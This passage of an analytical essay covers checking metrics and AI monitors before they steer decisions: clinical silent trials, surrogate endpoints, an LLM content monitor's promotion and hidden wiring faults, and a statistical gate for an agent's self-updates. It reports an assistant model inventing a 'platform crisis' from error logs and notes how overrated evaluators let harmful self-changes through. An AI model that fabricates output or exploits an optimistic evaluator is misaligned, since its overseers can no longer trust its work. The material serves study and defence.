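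People had to supply this reference, and people disagree about such notes. In a separate experiment, 17 research staff labelled 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. The help raised their agreement on the grades of current side effects from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The odds of a complete match with the reference labels also rose by 45%, but Gallifant and colleagues found no detectable improvement in overall grade accuracy. The most likely reason agreement rose is that the staff had all seen the same suggestions. If the hospital used assisted staff to produce its reference labels, it would partly be checking the system against itself. For the same reason, the institute's specialists should grade summaries before they see the judge's scores.

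In February 2026, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) announced a scoping review of silent trials, led by the university's researchers and published in *Nature Health*. The review found no formal guidelines for running these trials. Teams varied greatly in how they ran them and what they measured, and some reported metrics that had no clinical use. There is also little research on what happens later. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies of clinical AI after development and kept 18 out of 1,214 records. Only a few of the 18 followed a model in live use, and the evidence came mostly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology.

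### Acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A silent trial may be the last chance to check a model against outcomes it has not affected. The kidney model is checked against surgeons' decisions to operate, and once surgeons see its score, those decisions may depend partly on the score.

A hypothetical model monitors 1,000 patients to warn doctors of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. It raises alerts for 100 of them. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would go into shock, as would 10 of the other 900. Doctors respond to the alerts with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent 30 of the 40 cases. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* uses the same treatment in a similar example.

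| | Silent | Doctors act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among the 100 patients with an alert | 40 | 10 |
| Shock among the other 900 patients | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts followed by shock | 40% | 10% |
| Share of shock cases that had an alert | 80% | 50% |

The model is as good as before and has spared 30 people, but it looks much worse by the usual measures. A hospital that trusted those measures might retrain or abandon it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found the same effect in simulations. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the model's apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the apparent share of correct alerts was off by about 65%.

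Ansari and colleagues correct for this by adding back the cases that treatment prevented:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (cases prevented ÷ alerts)

In the example, that is 10% + 30 ÷ 100 = 40%. Nobody can count the prevented cases, so the hospital must estimate them from the treatment's effect and from how much more often doctors now give it. The correction worked well in simulations, but in a real hospital it depends on the estimate accounting for everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill, which the hospital can't test. The hospital could instead withhold the alerts for a random sample of patients to get outcomes the alerts didn't affect. But once doctors rely on the alerts, withholding them may put those patients at risk.

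The opposite error is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

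In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. While everyone is treated, 70 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast tumours survive for six months, and the model has an AUROC of 0.65. After the change, 70 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast tumours do. Twenty more people have died, and the AUROC has risen to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

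A calibration check would show a change here, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survive. But it would also show a change in the septic shock example, where the alerts did good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting, that a model whose predictions are well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because its use has not changed any outcomes. A team that promotes a metric to improve results should therefore expect the metric's calibration to shift. The team then has to find out whether people are better or worse off, because the metric's accuracy doesn't show this.

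### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A trial that measures survival needs many patients and years of follow-up, so drug developers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In cancer, a common one is the share of patients whose tumours shrink. *Overcoming the challenges of drug development in platinum-resistant ovarian cancer* notes that a trial can measure this without a control group, which helps make it the most common surrogate behind accelerated approvals. When a regulator approves a drug based on a surrogate, it lets a metric steer its decision.

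The best-known failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and this damage may cause extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that these beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Patients with many extra beats were also more likely to die. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, so it was reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

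The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, had at least six extra beats an hour and hearts that pumped no more strongly than a set limit. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient. If the drugs suppressed the extra beats, they randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown a good result on the surrogate. The table covers encainide and flecainide, the two drugs the investigators stopped first, and uses counts from the trial's 1991 report, after an average follow-up of ten months.

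| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats, including cardiac arrests | 43 | 16 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. The investigators stopped testing both after an interim analysis in 1989 and continued with a third, moricizine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they ended that trial early too, after more deaths and cardiac arrests in the moricizine group. The same paper notes that dangerous episodes were about as common with the drugs as without them, but more of the episodes were fatal with the drugs, a difference that a count of extra beats can't show.

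*Outcome based subgroup analysis* discusses a much smaller trial with the same pattern, which compared another such drug, lorcainide, with a placebo in 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. Among those whose hearts the investigators could still monitor in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe irregular heartbeats, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, as had 1 of the 47 on the placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular heartbeats. This was true of the surrogate, though the heartbeat comparison unfairly favoured the drug because it excluded patients who had died.

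CAST's result also has a limited scope. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines stretched it to related drugs and to heart diseases that the trial never studied. Most of the trial's patients had recently had a heart attack, at a time when few received treatment to reopen their arteries. A metric that fails in one setting may still be useful in another, but someone would have to show that with new evidence.

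### What a surrogate has to satisfy

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A valid surrogate is one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once its value is known, the treatment must provide no further information:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

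For CAST, this would mean that two patients with the same number of extra beats have the same risk of death, whether they take flecainide or a placebo. The total risk in either group would then depend only on how many of its patients have each number of beats:

P(death | treatment) = Σ P(death | number of beats) × P(number of beats | treatment)

If fewer beats mean a lower risk, and the drug reduces them, this sum must be smaller for the drug group. In CAST, deaths went up, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of beats did not capture, and the criterion fails.

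Correlation across patients can't rule out such a failure. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in 30 of 100 patients, and those 30 live for two years while the other 70 live for one. Shrinkage predicts survival perfectly. But the 30 may have been healthier to begin with and would have lived for two years without the drug, in which case it shrank their tumours without extending anyone's life.

A randomised trial removes this problem for the drug it tests, because the two groups are alike at the start. But checking Prentice's criterion in that trial requires survival data, and once researchers have enough of that data, they hardly need the surrogate. The check is also imperfect because the treatment changes the surrogate. Patients in the two groups who reach the same value may therefore differ in other ways, and comparing them loses some of the benefit of randomising.

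Researchers who want to use a surrogate for the next drug therefore look at many randomised trials together. For each trial, they plot the drug's effect on the surrogate against its effect on survival. If drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also extend life more, researchers can predict a new drug's effect on survival from its effect on the surrogate. This is why regulators want trial evidence as well as a correlation across patients before they rely fully on a surrogate. The prediction is less reliable for a drug that works in a new way, because it may have effects that none of the earlier drugs had.

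The institute could collect this kind of evidence by treating each change to its agent as a trial. Whenever it tries a new prompt or model, it could ask the specialists to grade a blind sample from the old and new versions, then check whether the changes that raised the judge's average score also raised the specialists' average. This would be better evidence about steering than agreement on individual summaries, which was a poor guide in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But the institute would need a fair number of changes, and a method that worked for new prompts might fail for training, which can change the agent much more.

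### Accelerated approval

People with a fatal illness may not have time to wait for this evidence. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions with an unmet medical need. As *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* explains, the company has to show that the drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, a lower standard than for a surrogate with an established link to the outcome. The company must run confirmatory trials after approval. If the trials fail to confirm a benefit, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

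The record for cancer drugs is mixed. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* counted 87 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval and were still on the market. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them, or 22%. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers approvals from 1992 to 2022, found a significant survival benefit in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. Only 35 of those trials reported results on quality of life, and 14 found a significant benefit.

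The remaining drugs may still be useful despite these figures. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer advances, which can hide a gain in survival. Many trials also weren't designed to measure survival, which is a problem in itself. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them, every required confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. Such a trial can show that a drug's effect on a tumour lasts, but not directly whether patients live longer or feel better.

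Many of the promised trials also come late or not at all. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales.

Withdrawal has been slow even after a clear failure. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the drug until 2023. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 without clear evidence that it helped patients, and its maker, Biogen, itself dropped the drug three years later, according to Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026).

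Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. The institute could easily copy the first change by having the specialists start grading a random sample of summaries, including ones the judge would block, before it lets the judge block anything. That way, the check wouldn't depend on someone finding the time later.

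The pathway is still used regularly under the new rules. By mid-April 2026, the year's accelerated approvals included Avlayah, for a rare disease, and Kresladi, a gene therapy for a childhood disorder. That month, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the value of drugs, called for better-chosen surrogates and stronger enforcement of the duty to finish confirmatory trials. It also proposed scoring the quality of each trial's evidence to identify early which trials were likely to run late or prove inconclusive. The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include large drug companies, replied that the pathway was largely working as intended and that its benefits to patients outweighed the risks.

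The figures are compatible with both positions, which differ in how they weigh early access against the chance of taking an ineffective drug. Leaving the question open for years is harder to defend. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, September 2026) reported from the FDA's records that many of the drug and device studies the agency lets companies complete after approval were behind schedule or overdue.

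BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the FDA lowered its default standard for drug approval from two well-run trials to one, plus supporting evidence such as data on how the drug works. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets expected the agency to keep asking for more evidence when a trial relies on a short-term surrogate, but they did not know how it would use that discretion.

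## A content monitor promoted after 26 days without an alarm

Hospitals that run a silent trial usually learn the outcomes if they wait. But a monitor for rare failures may run for months without one occurring, and its log then shows only that it raised no alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wei Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that was promoted based on such a log.

The monitor checks a personal assistant that runs on language models and has about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which write digests for the user. Wu's earlier study of the same system, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), covers 22 failures over eight weeks in which no usable warning reached a person. People found about 70% of such failures by reading the output, while 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks mostly kept passing.

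In one case, a stray character corrupted a request to a language model, and the resulting error messages ended up in the notes for a nightly digest. The model writing the digest treated them as news and produced a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No crisis had occurred. Wu built the monitor to catch output like this, in which an internal error is turned into fluent, believable text.

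### Five rules and a judge

The monitor runs once a day, at 06:30, and begins with five fixed rules. The first flags error codes and similar stray text in output meant for the user. The second flags blogs or social-media posts introduced with phrases such as "research shows". The third flags exact phrases from earlier fabrications, including the announcement of a software release that never happened. The fourth flags claims that one thing "is essentially" another if they lack a required evidence tag. The fifth flags filler that appears three or more times and headings with nothing under them.

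If a rule fires, a judge reads the document and must quote, word for word, the passage that shows the fault. A program searches the document for each quotation and discards any it can't find. If no quotation survives, the verdict becomes "clean". Wu accepts that this will miss some real faults, because the monitor's model had already invented one. It had received only the first 2,000 characters of a sound document and reported that the document broke off midway.

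The quotation rule alone might not have prevented that mistake, since the half-word at the end of the sample does appear in the document. A search can confirm that the quoted words are there, but not that they show a fault. Wu therefore also tells the judge when it is reading a sample.

By default, the judge reads only documents that a rule has flagged, so it can't find a failure that all five rules miss. Wu hopes that a judge comparing text with its sources will eventually detect new kinds of failure, but someone would first have to change the default so that the judge also reads unflagged documents.

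### What the offline test measured

Before deployment, the rules faced 14 test documents:

| Test documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 past failures of kinds the rules were written for | 6 caught |
| 4 sound documents | 0 false alarms |
| 4 failures of kinds no rule was written for | 0 caught |

These results describe the rules alone, because the offline test doesn't call the judge. Wu gives no accuracy figure for the judge at all.

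Catching all six past failures is a modest achievement, since Wu wrote the rules after studying failures like them. More usefully, the test also reran the monitor on each failure with the rule that should catch it switched off. Each time, the failure got through, so each rule was responsible for catching the failure Wu said it caught.

The assistant's history explains the precaution. *When Errors Become Narratives* recounts that 67 of its automatic checks had run an empty string of code for months, so they always passed. The team discovered this when they deliberately broke something a new check was supposed to guard and the check still passed. The institute could test its judge in a similar way by having it score a summary without seeing the paper. If a summary that misrepresents the paper gets the same low score with or without the paper, the judge is probably reacting to the summary's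 style.

The four missed failures included an invented conference acceptance, which reads just like a true one. But the score of 0 out of 4 isn't a fair estimate of how often the rules miss new failures, because Wu chose cases that no rule covered. A new failure may join the "past failures" group only if the rules catch it, and otherwise it goes into the group they miss. People will therefore learn little from the catch rates of 100% and 0% as the collection grows. Reporting the share of all new cases that the rules caught on arrival would be more informative.

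The monitor also cannot detect most of the assistant's failures. Wu labelled 24 incidents and found that the monitor could read all the evidence of three and part of the evidence of five. The other 16, including a backup that failed for 60 days, left no evidence in the text sent to the user.

Wu made these labels with Claude, an AI assistant that also helped build the monitor and drafted the paper. No outsider labelled the incidents independently. The code and incident reports are public, so others can rerun the offline test, but they would still have to trust or redo the decisions about which failures this kind of monitor could have detected.

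### Promotion criteria written in advance

In observe-only mode, the monitor's findings appeared in their own section of a daily report. After promotion, they would lower the assistant's quality scores and trigger an alert to a person.

In the trial run on 29 June 2026, the rule against repeated filler fired on star ratings, which about ten sources used properly. This false alarm would have recurred every day, and Wu fixed it the same day by making the rule ignore repeated text with too little description in it. None of the five rules fired in the 26 days from 30 June to 25 July, though a separate check in the same daily job raised two false alarms during that time.

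Wu had built the monitor and had an obvious interest in seeing it succeed. But some useful defences in the same system had stayed in observe-only mode because people were too cautious to promote them, so there was a risk of bias in either direction. Wu's answer was pre-registration, a practice from experimental science in which researchers commit to their rules before looking at the data. The monitor could be promoted if it met all three of these conditions:

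- It had no unfixed false alarm that recurred daily or across several sources.
- It had made at least one confirmed catch, or had completed a window without alarms.
- It needed almost no calls to a language model on days without alarms.

On 24 July, Wu checked the record and found that the monitor met all three, using the clause that accepted a window without alarms. The promotion took effect the next day.

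Pre-registration prevented Wu from inventing a convenient condition after studying the record. It offers less protection here than in a blinded experiment, because a person was reading the findings in a daily report and only the team reviewed its rules. The bigger problem is that a monitor that never read any documents would meet all the conditions, since it would have no false alarms, a clean window and no running costs. Only the offline test gave any reason to think that the promoted monitor was better than that.

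Wu also set the rules for analysing the first two weeks after promotion. The paper says they were in place before that period began, but dates them to 31 July, five days after its first day. The analysis left out one day because its record didn't show which mode the monitor was in, and another because the computer was off. The remaining 12 days contained no alarms, so the discrepancy in dates made little difference.

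The planned measure was precision:

precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

With no alarms, precision is 0 ÷ 0, and Wu reports it as undefined, as the rules required, rather than claiming 100% because there were no false alarms. The judge runs only when a rule fires, and none fired in either window, so it gained a part in sending alerts without having given a verdict in either.

### What silence shows

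The quiet days do provide some evidence about false alarms. If each day has the same independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the silence:

95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. The limit is 22.1% for 12 days and 10.9% for 26 days, or about one false alarm every nine days. For the four sound documents in the offline test, the limit is 53%, so the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 50%.

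For longer records, 3 ÷ n is close enough. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. By 5 October, the promoted monitor had logged another 56 days without an alarm. Over all 94 days, the limit falls to about 3%, although the monitor changed slightly in August, when Wu added a sixth rule.

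The days are probably not independent. An error like the one with the star ratings would recur every day, so 26 days without an alarm are stronger evidence against that kind of error than the formula suggests. They are weaker evidence against an error that appears only when a source changes its layout, since few sources may have done so in that time.

None of this helps with missed failures. The log looks the same on a day when the monitor misses a failure as on a day when there is nothing to catch. Suppose a relevant failure occurs on one day in 60, and compare a perfect monitor with one that never raises an alarm. The perfect monitor has a 65% chance of staying silent for 26 days:

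(59 ÷ 60)²⁶ ≈ 0.65

The useless monitor is certain to stay silent, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that this monitor is the perfect one at 39% after 26 silent days. If silence were the only evidence, that chance would keep falling as the silence continued, reaching 17% after 94 days.

Evidence that no failures occurred would change this. Wu has some for the 12 days after promotion, when people read the output and found no failures of the kind the monitor was meant to catch. But the monitor's log adds nothing to what those readers found.

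### Why waiting may take years

The team would need a reasonable number of failures to estimate what share the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 24 of 30 failures, the estimate would be 80%, give or take about 14 percentage points. At one failure every 60 days, collecting 30 would take about five years. By then the assistant might be using different models and sources, so the early failures might no longer be relevant.

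Failures were more common in the spring. Three of the 24 labelled incidents were fully within the monitor's reach, and if all three fell in the eight weeks of the earlier study, there was one about every 19 days. At that rate, 30 such incidents would take a year and a half to accumulate. But the rate was unlikely to last, because the team fixed the causes, and a team that is good at repairs waits longer to find out whether its monitor works. Wu acknowledges that the repairs may have made the failures rarer by the time the monitor was running.

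If failures had continued at the spring rate of one every 19 days, the chance of none in 94 days would be below 1%. This rough estimate suggests that either failures had become rarer or the monitor was missing some.

The institute could be in a much better position, depending on how often its agent makes mistakes. If one summary in ten is bad, the specialists would find about 30 bad ones by reading a random sample of 300. If only one in a thousand is bad, they would have to read 30,000 to find that many, which is nearly three years of the agent's output. They would also have to sample from all the summaries, because reading only those with low scores would miss the bad ones that the judge scored highly.

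### Promoting or waiting

Wu argues that insisting on a confirmed catch is a bias, since a useful monitor might then never be promoted. This happens to security measures. Websites can publish a content security policy, which restricts what a page may load, and can first run it in a report-only mode that blocks nothing. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) cites a study of highly ranked sites from 2012 to 2018 in which 56% never moved beyond report-only mode. Some may have had good reasons, but the figure suggests that an observation stage can easily become permanent.

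The promotion also gave the monitor little power. An alarm lowers a score and flags a document for a person to review, and changing one setting returns the monitor to observe-only mode. Even at the upper limit of 10.9%, the monitor would raise only about three false alarms a month.

Those false alarms could still be a problem because real failures are so rare. Twenty-six days without an alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 10.9%, which over 60 days would produce six or seven false alarms for every real failure. Even if the monitor caught every failure, only about 13% of its alarms would be for real failures, and people might start to ignore them.

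A more serious objection is that promotion can change what people check for themselves. The team had been spending half an hour a week reading the assistant's output as a user would. Wu says the monitor now searches for known kinds of failure so that people can concentrate on new ones. This gives the monitor more authority than permission to send alerts would, because people may stop looking for anything they think it covers. One of the four failures it missed offline was a reworded version of a known kind, in which error messages appeared in the text but no longer contained error codes. Someone relying on the monitor to catch that kind of failure could easily miss it too.

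The evidence therefore seems good enough to let the monitor send alerts, but too weak to justify reducing what people read. Wu's clause about clean windows would be safer if it also required a known failure planted in the live system (an anchor) to produce an alert that reaches a person. This would show that the monitor was connected without waiting for a real failure.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for the requests and replies of AI agents, has a more demanding procedure. A new version must meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed before it runs in shadow mode on a sample of real traffic. It then blocks traffic on a limited scale before becoming fully active, and a person reviews every activation. Because the version must prove its value before shadow mode, a lack of incidents during that period can't delay the proof. But setting the security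 threshold still requires test cases with known answers, which may not exist for a novel task.

### Was the monitor switched on?

Wu checked the switch before using it and found two faults. First, the program that started the monitor never loaded the file containing the mode setting. If the team had changed the setting to "on", the monitor would have stayed in observe-only mode while everyone believed it was active. Second, automatic tests running on the same computer as the real system had been adding made-up failures to the monitor's score history roughly three times a day for about two months. Wu excluded those entries and stopped the tests from writing more.

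A third fault remained after the switch. The program added the monitor's findings only after it had built the instructions for scoring the assistant, so the findings couldn't affect the scores, although the daily report described them as doing so. An audit of the code found the error on the first day. The error wasn't visible in the scores, because a monitor with no findings leaves them unchanged whether or not it is connected. A planted failure would have exposed both this fault and the missing setting.

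The same audit found an error in how the monitor reported the judge's confidence. If the judge was 90% confident that a flagged document was clean, the monitor would have displayed 90% confidence that it was faulty. Anyone who later used those numbers for calibration would have had some of them backwards.

Wu lists ten such faults in the monitor by the end of the study, and people or code audits had to find nearly all of them. An eleventh, found on 28 September, weakens the record of days without an alarm. When a source produced several sections in a day, the monitor had been reading only the last one. The record therefore can't show whether the monitor would have raised false alarms or missed failures in the text it skipped.

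Mistakes like these also occur in larger and more public projects. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on shared tests. On an airline customer-service test, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 percentage points. But the grader ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways, so it graded just 51% of the general agent's attempts, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. After Liu graded them, the two agents were level. The archive also listed some of the grader's actions as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 records, much as the tests had contaminated Wu's history. In both projects the wrong numbers looked ordinary, and someone had to compare them with lower-level records or read the code to find the cause.

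### Failures that people found first

On 18 August, a person reading a routine nightly digest noticed two faults in how it labelled its sources. It contained an invented credibility grade, and a social-media source had a grade meant for industrial practice. None of the monitor's five rules could detect either fault. Under the pre-registered rules, a failure that a person finds first counts as a miss for the monitor, but these came too late to be included in the study's figures. Wu added the sixth rule, which flags both faults, the same day.

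Later that month, a reader noticed that nearly all the citations in the digest came from a single month. A program had been taking its sample from one end of the archive. The first repair passed all 22 of its tests, but it only moved the bias to the other end, and a person had to notice the problem again. The tests checked that the new sampling worked as designed, but not which months the user would see. After a second repair, Wu added an automatic check that raises an alarm if a digest cites fewer than three different months or takes more than 80% of its dates from one.

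## An update gate that corrects for its evaluator's optimism

A person reading Wu's digest caught the failed repair that the tests had missed. But an agent that rewrites its own prompts, memory or tools could propose changes faster than people can read the results, so it has to use an evaluator (a metric that scores the old and new versions) to choose which changes to keep. If the evaluator overrates a change, the agent keeps it and builds later changes on it.

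In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Subodh Lonkar, an independent researcher, describes Evidence-Governed Evolution, a gate that controls which of its own updates an AI agent adopts. The gate can rely on an imperfect evaluator, provided that the amount by which the evaluator overrates that particular update has been measured against a reference. With this design, one can calculate how many trusted judgements each decision requires.

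### From a measured gain to a guaranteed one

Suppose the institute's agent proposes a new prompt for itself. The institute freezes the prompt, so the version it tests is the version it would adopt. It has already fixed what it will measure and how large an improvement is worth having.

The new prompt must beat the current one by a set threshold on at least one main measure, such as how sound the summaries are. It must also score no more than slightly below a baseline on every quality the institute wants to protect, such as readability. The baseline is an earlier version that stays the same across proposals. If the institute compared each version only with its predecessor, 20 changes could each pass while losing 0.02, for a total loss of 0.40.

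For each test, the evaluator scores both versions' summaries of the same n papers, which played no part in developing the prompt. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the difference on any paper lies between −1 and 1. Call the average difference d̄. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true value, gives a cautious version of it:

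lower bound on measured gain = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) ÷ n)

Here e is the chance the institute accepts that this bound is too high. On a separate sample of m papers, the evaluator and the reference both score both versions. The evaluator's optimism on a paper is the gain it reports minus the gain the reference reports, which lies between −2 and 2. If its average is w̄, and c is the accepted chance of error, then

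upper bound on optimism = w̄ + √(8 ln(1/c) ÷ m)

lower bound on true gain = lower bound on measured gain − upper bound on optimism

If the evaluator reports a gain of 0.35 and the calibration sample gives an optimism estimate of 0.10, each with a margin of error of 0.05, then the gain before correction is at least 0.30 and the optimism is at most 0.15. The guaranteed gain is therefore 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the new prompt would pass a threshold of 0.05. The "true" gain is only the gain the reference would measure, so the gate can't catch a mistake that the specialists always make.

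The institute has to measure the evaluator's optimism again for each new prompt, because a new prompt might produce more confident or better formatted summaries, which the evaluator might score higher even if they are no sounder. Lonkar would accept a shared calibration only with a separate argument that it holds for every change the agent could propose, and that would be hard to show for an agent that can rewrite almost anything about itself. The test papers also have to be new each time, because once the agent has the results, its next proposal may suit those papers in particular.

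Repeated testing also gives luck more chances. If 20 useless changes each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The gate therefore divides a single error budget α among all the tests it will ever run. For the j-th change, with R tests,

e = c = 3α ÷ (π²j²R)

These shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds α, no matter how many changes the agent proposes. The count j never restarts, even after a rejection.

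### The price of one decision

Lonkar gives sample sizes that are large enough for a good change to pass. Let g be the amount by which the true gain exceeds the threshold, and s the share of g set aside for error in the evaluation sample, with the rest going to calibration:

n ≥ 8 ln(1/e) ÷ (s²g²)

m ≥ 32 ln(1/c) ÷ ((1 − s)²g²)

For the first change, with two tests and a 5% error budget, e and c are both 0.0076, and ln(1/e) is 4.8797. If the true gain is 0.20 above the threshold and the institute splits the margin equally, each test needs

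n ≥ 8 × 4.8797 ÷ (0.5² × 0.2²) ≈ 3,904 pairs scored by the evaluator

m ≥ 32 × 4.8797 ÷ (0.5² × 0.2²) ≈ 15,615 pairs scored by the reference as well

At these sizes, both margins of error are 0.05. Suppose a change has a true gain of 0.25 and the threshold is 0.05. Even if the error in each sample lowers the estimated gain by the full 0.05, and the gate then subtracts another 0.05 for each sample, the remaining 0.05 meets the threshold and the change passes.

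At half an hour a pair, 15,615 pairs would take one specialist about 7,800 hours, or more than four working years. The second test would double that unless a single reading could supply both scores. Later changes need more pairs because each gets a smaller share of the error budget. Lonkar's own example, with three tests and a gap of only 0.10, requires 67,651 reference-scored pairs per test for the first change and 185,543 for the hundredth.

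The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a good change may well pass with fewer pairs. It is also conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible values and assumes the worst spread within it, even when the evaluator usually comes close to the reference.

This has an awkward consequence. Each reference-scored pair already contains the reference's own verdict on both versions, so the average of those verdicts estimates the true gain without any help from the evaluator. They range from −1 to 1, and the same reasoning applied to them alone gives

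m ≥ 8 ln(1/e) ÷ g² ≈ 976 pairs

The institute could therefore get the same guarantee with a sixteenth of the specialists' work by ignoring the evaluator. Splitting the margin unequally helps only partly. If the institute reserves a fifth of the margin for evaluation, it needs about 24,400 evaluator-scored pairs and 6,100 reference-scored ones. The number of reference-scored pairs can't fall below 3,904, however many evaluator scores the institute collects.

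The evaluator can save work only if the bounds depend on how much the scores vary. Lonkar mentions such bounds as an alternative. With these bounds and plenty of evaluator scores, the gate would need fewer reference-scored pairs than a direct comparison if the evaluator's optimism varied less from paper to paper than the true gain did.

### Ten changes, three thousand times

Lonkar has not tested the gate on a real agent. The evidence is a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each a series of ten proposed changes. Each change had an even chance of being good, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. The threshold was 0.05. The simulation compared the gate with an uncorrected version that used the same lower bound on the measured gain but made no allowance for optimism. With 5,000 evaluation pairs and 5,000 calibration pairs per test, the results were:

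| Evaluator's optimism | Campaigns in which the uncorrected gate accepted a harmful change | Same, corrected gate | Good changes accepted by the corrected gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |

The first column of results follows from arithmetic. With an optimism of 0.10, a harmful change appears to gain nothing, so both gates reject it. With an optimism of 0.25, it appears to gain 0.15, well above the threshold. The three campaigns that escaped probably contained no harmful changes, since about one campaign in 1,024 would consist of ten good changes. The simulation shows that the correction works when optimism is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show how often real evaluators are that optimistic.

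The uncorrected gate accepted every good change, while the corrected gate rejected between a quarter and a half of them at this sample size. With 20,000 pairs in each sample, the corrected gate also accepted them all. The test was unfavorable to the corrected gate in one respect, because every simulated calibration pair had the evaluator and the reference at opposite extremes. The errors of an evaluator that was usually nearly right would vary much less.

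The acceptance rates in the last column range from 52.6% to 76.2%, which is puzzling. The correction removes the optimism, so the level of optimism should hardly affect the rates, and a rough calculation from the stated design gives about two thirds in all three rows. Each row covers about 15,000 good changes, too many for chance to explain the spread. Lonkar offers no explanation, so it is safer to conclude only that small samples block many good changes.

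When a good change fails in this way, the result is inconclusive and the agent keeps its old version. An institute that can collect only a few labels could run the gate for years and adopt almost no changes, much as a metric can stay in observe-only mode indefinitely.

The correction also depends on the evaluator being about as optimistic on the calibration sample as on the evaluation sample. In another run, its optimism was 0.25 on the evaluation sample but only 0.05 on the calibration sample. The gate accepted at least one harmful change in all 3,000 campaigns, because a loss of 0.10 still looked like a gain of 0.10 after the correction. The institute could have the same problem if its specialists graded only short, easy papers. The large samples, with 100,000 pairs each, made the problem worse. With 5,000 pairs, the same formulas would have stopped most of these harmful changes, because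 the margins of error would have been too wide for the false gain to pass the gate.

Lonkar follows the gate with a small live trial, partly because an offline sample may not resemble real use.

### Letting the judge stretch the labels

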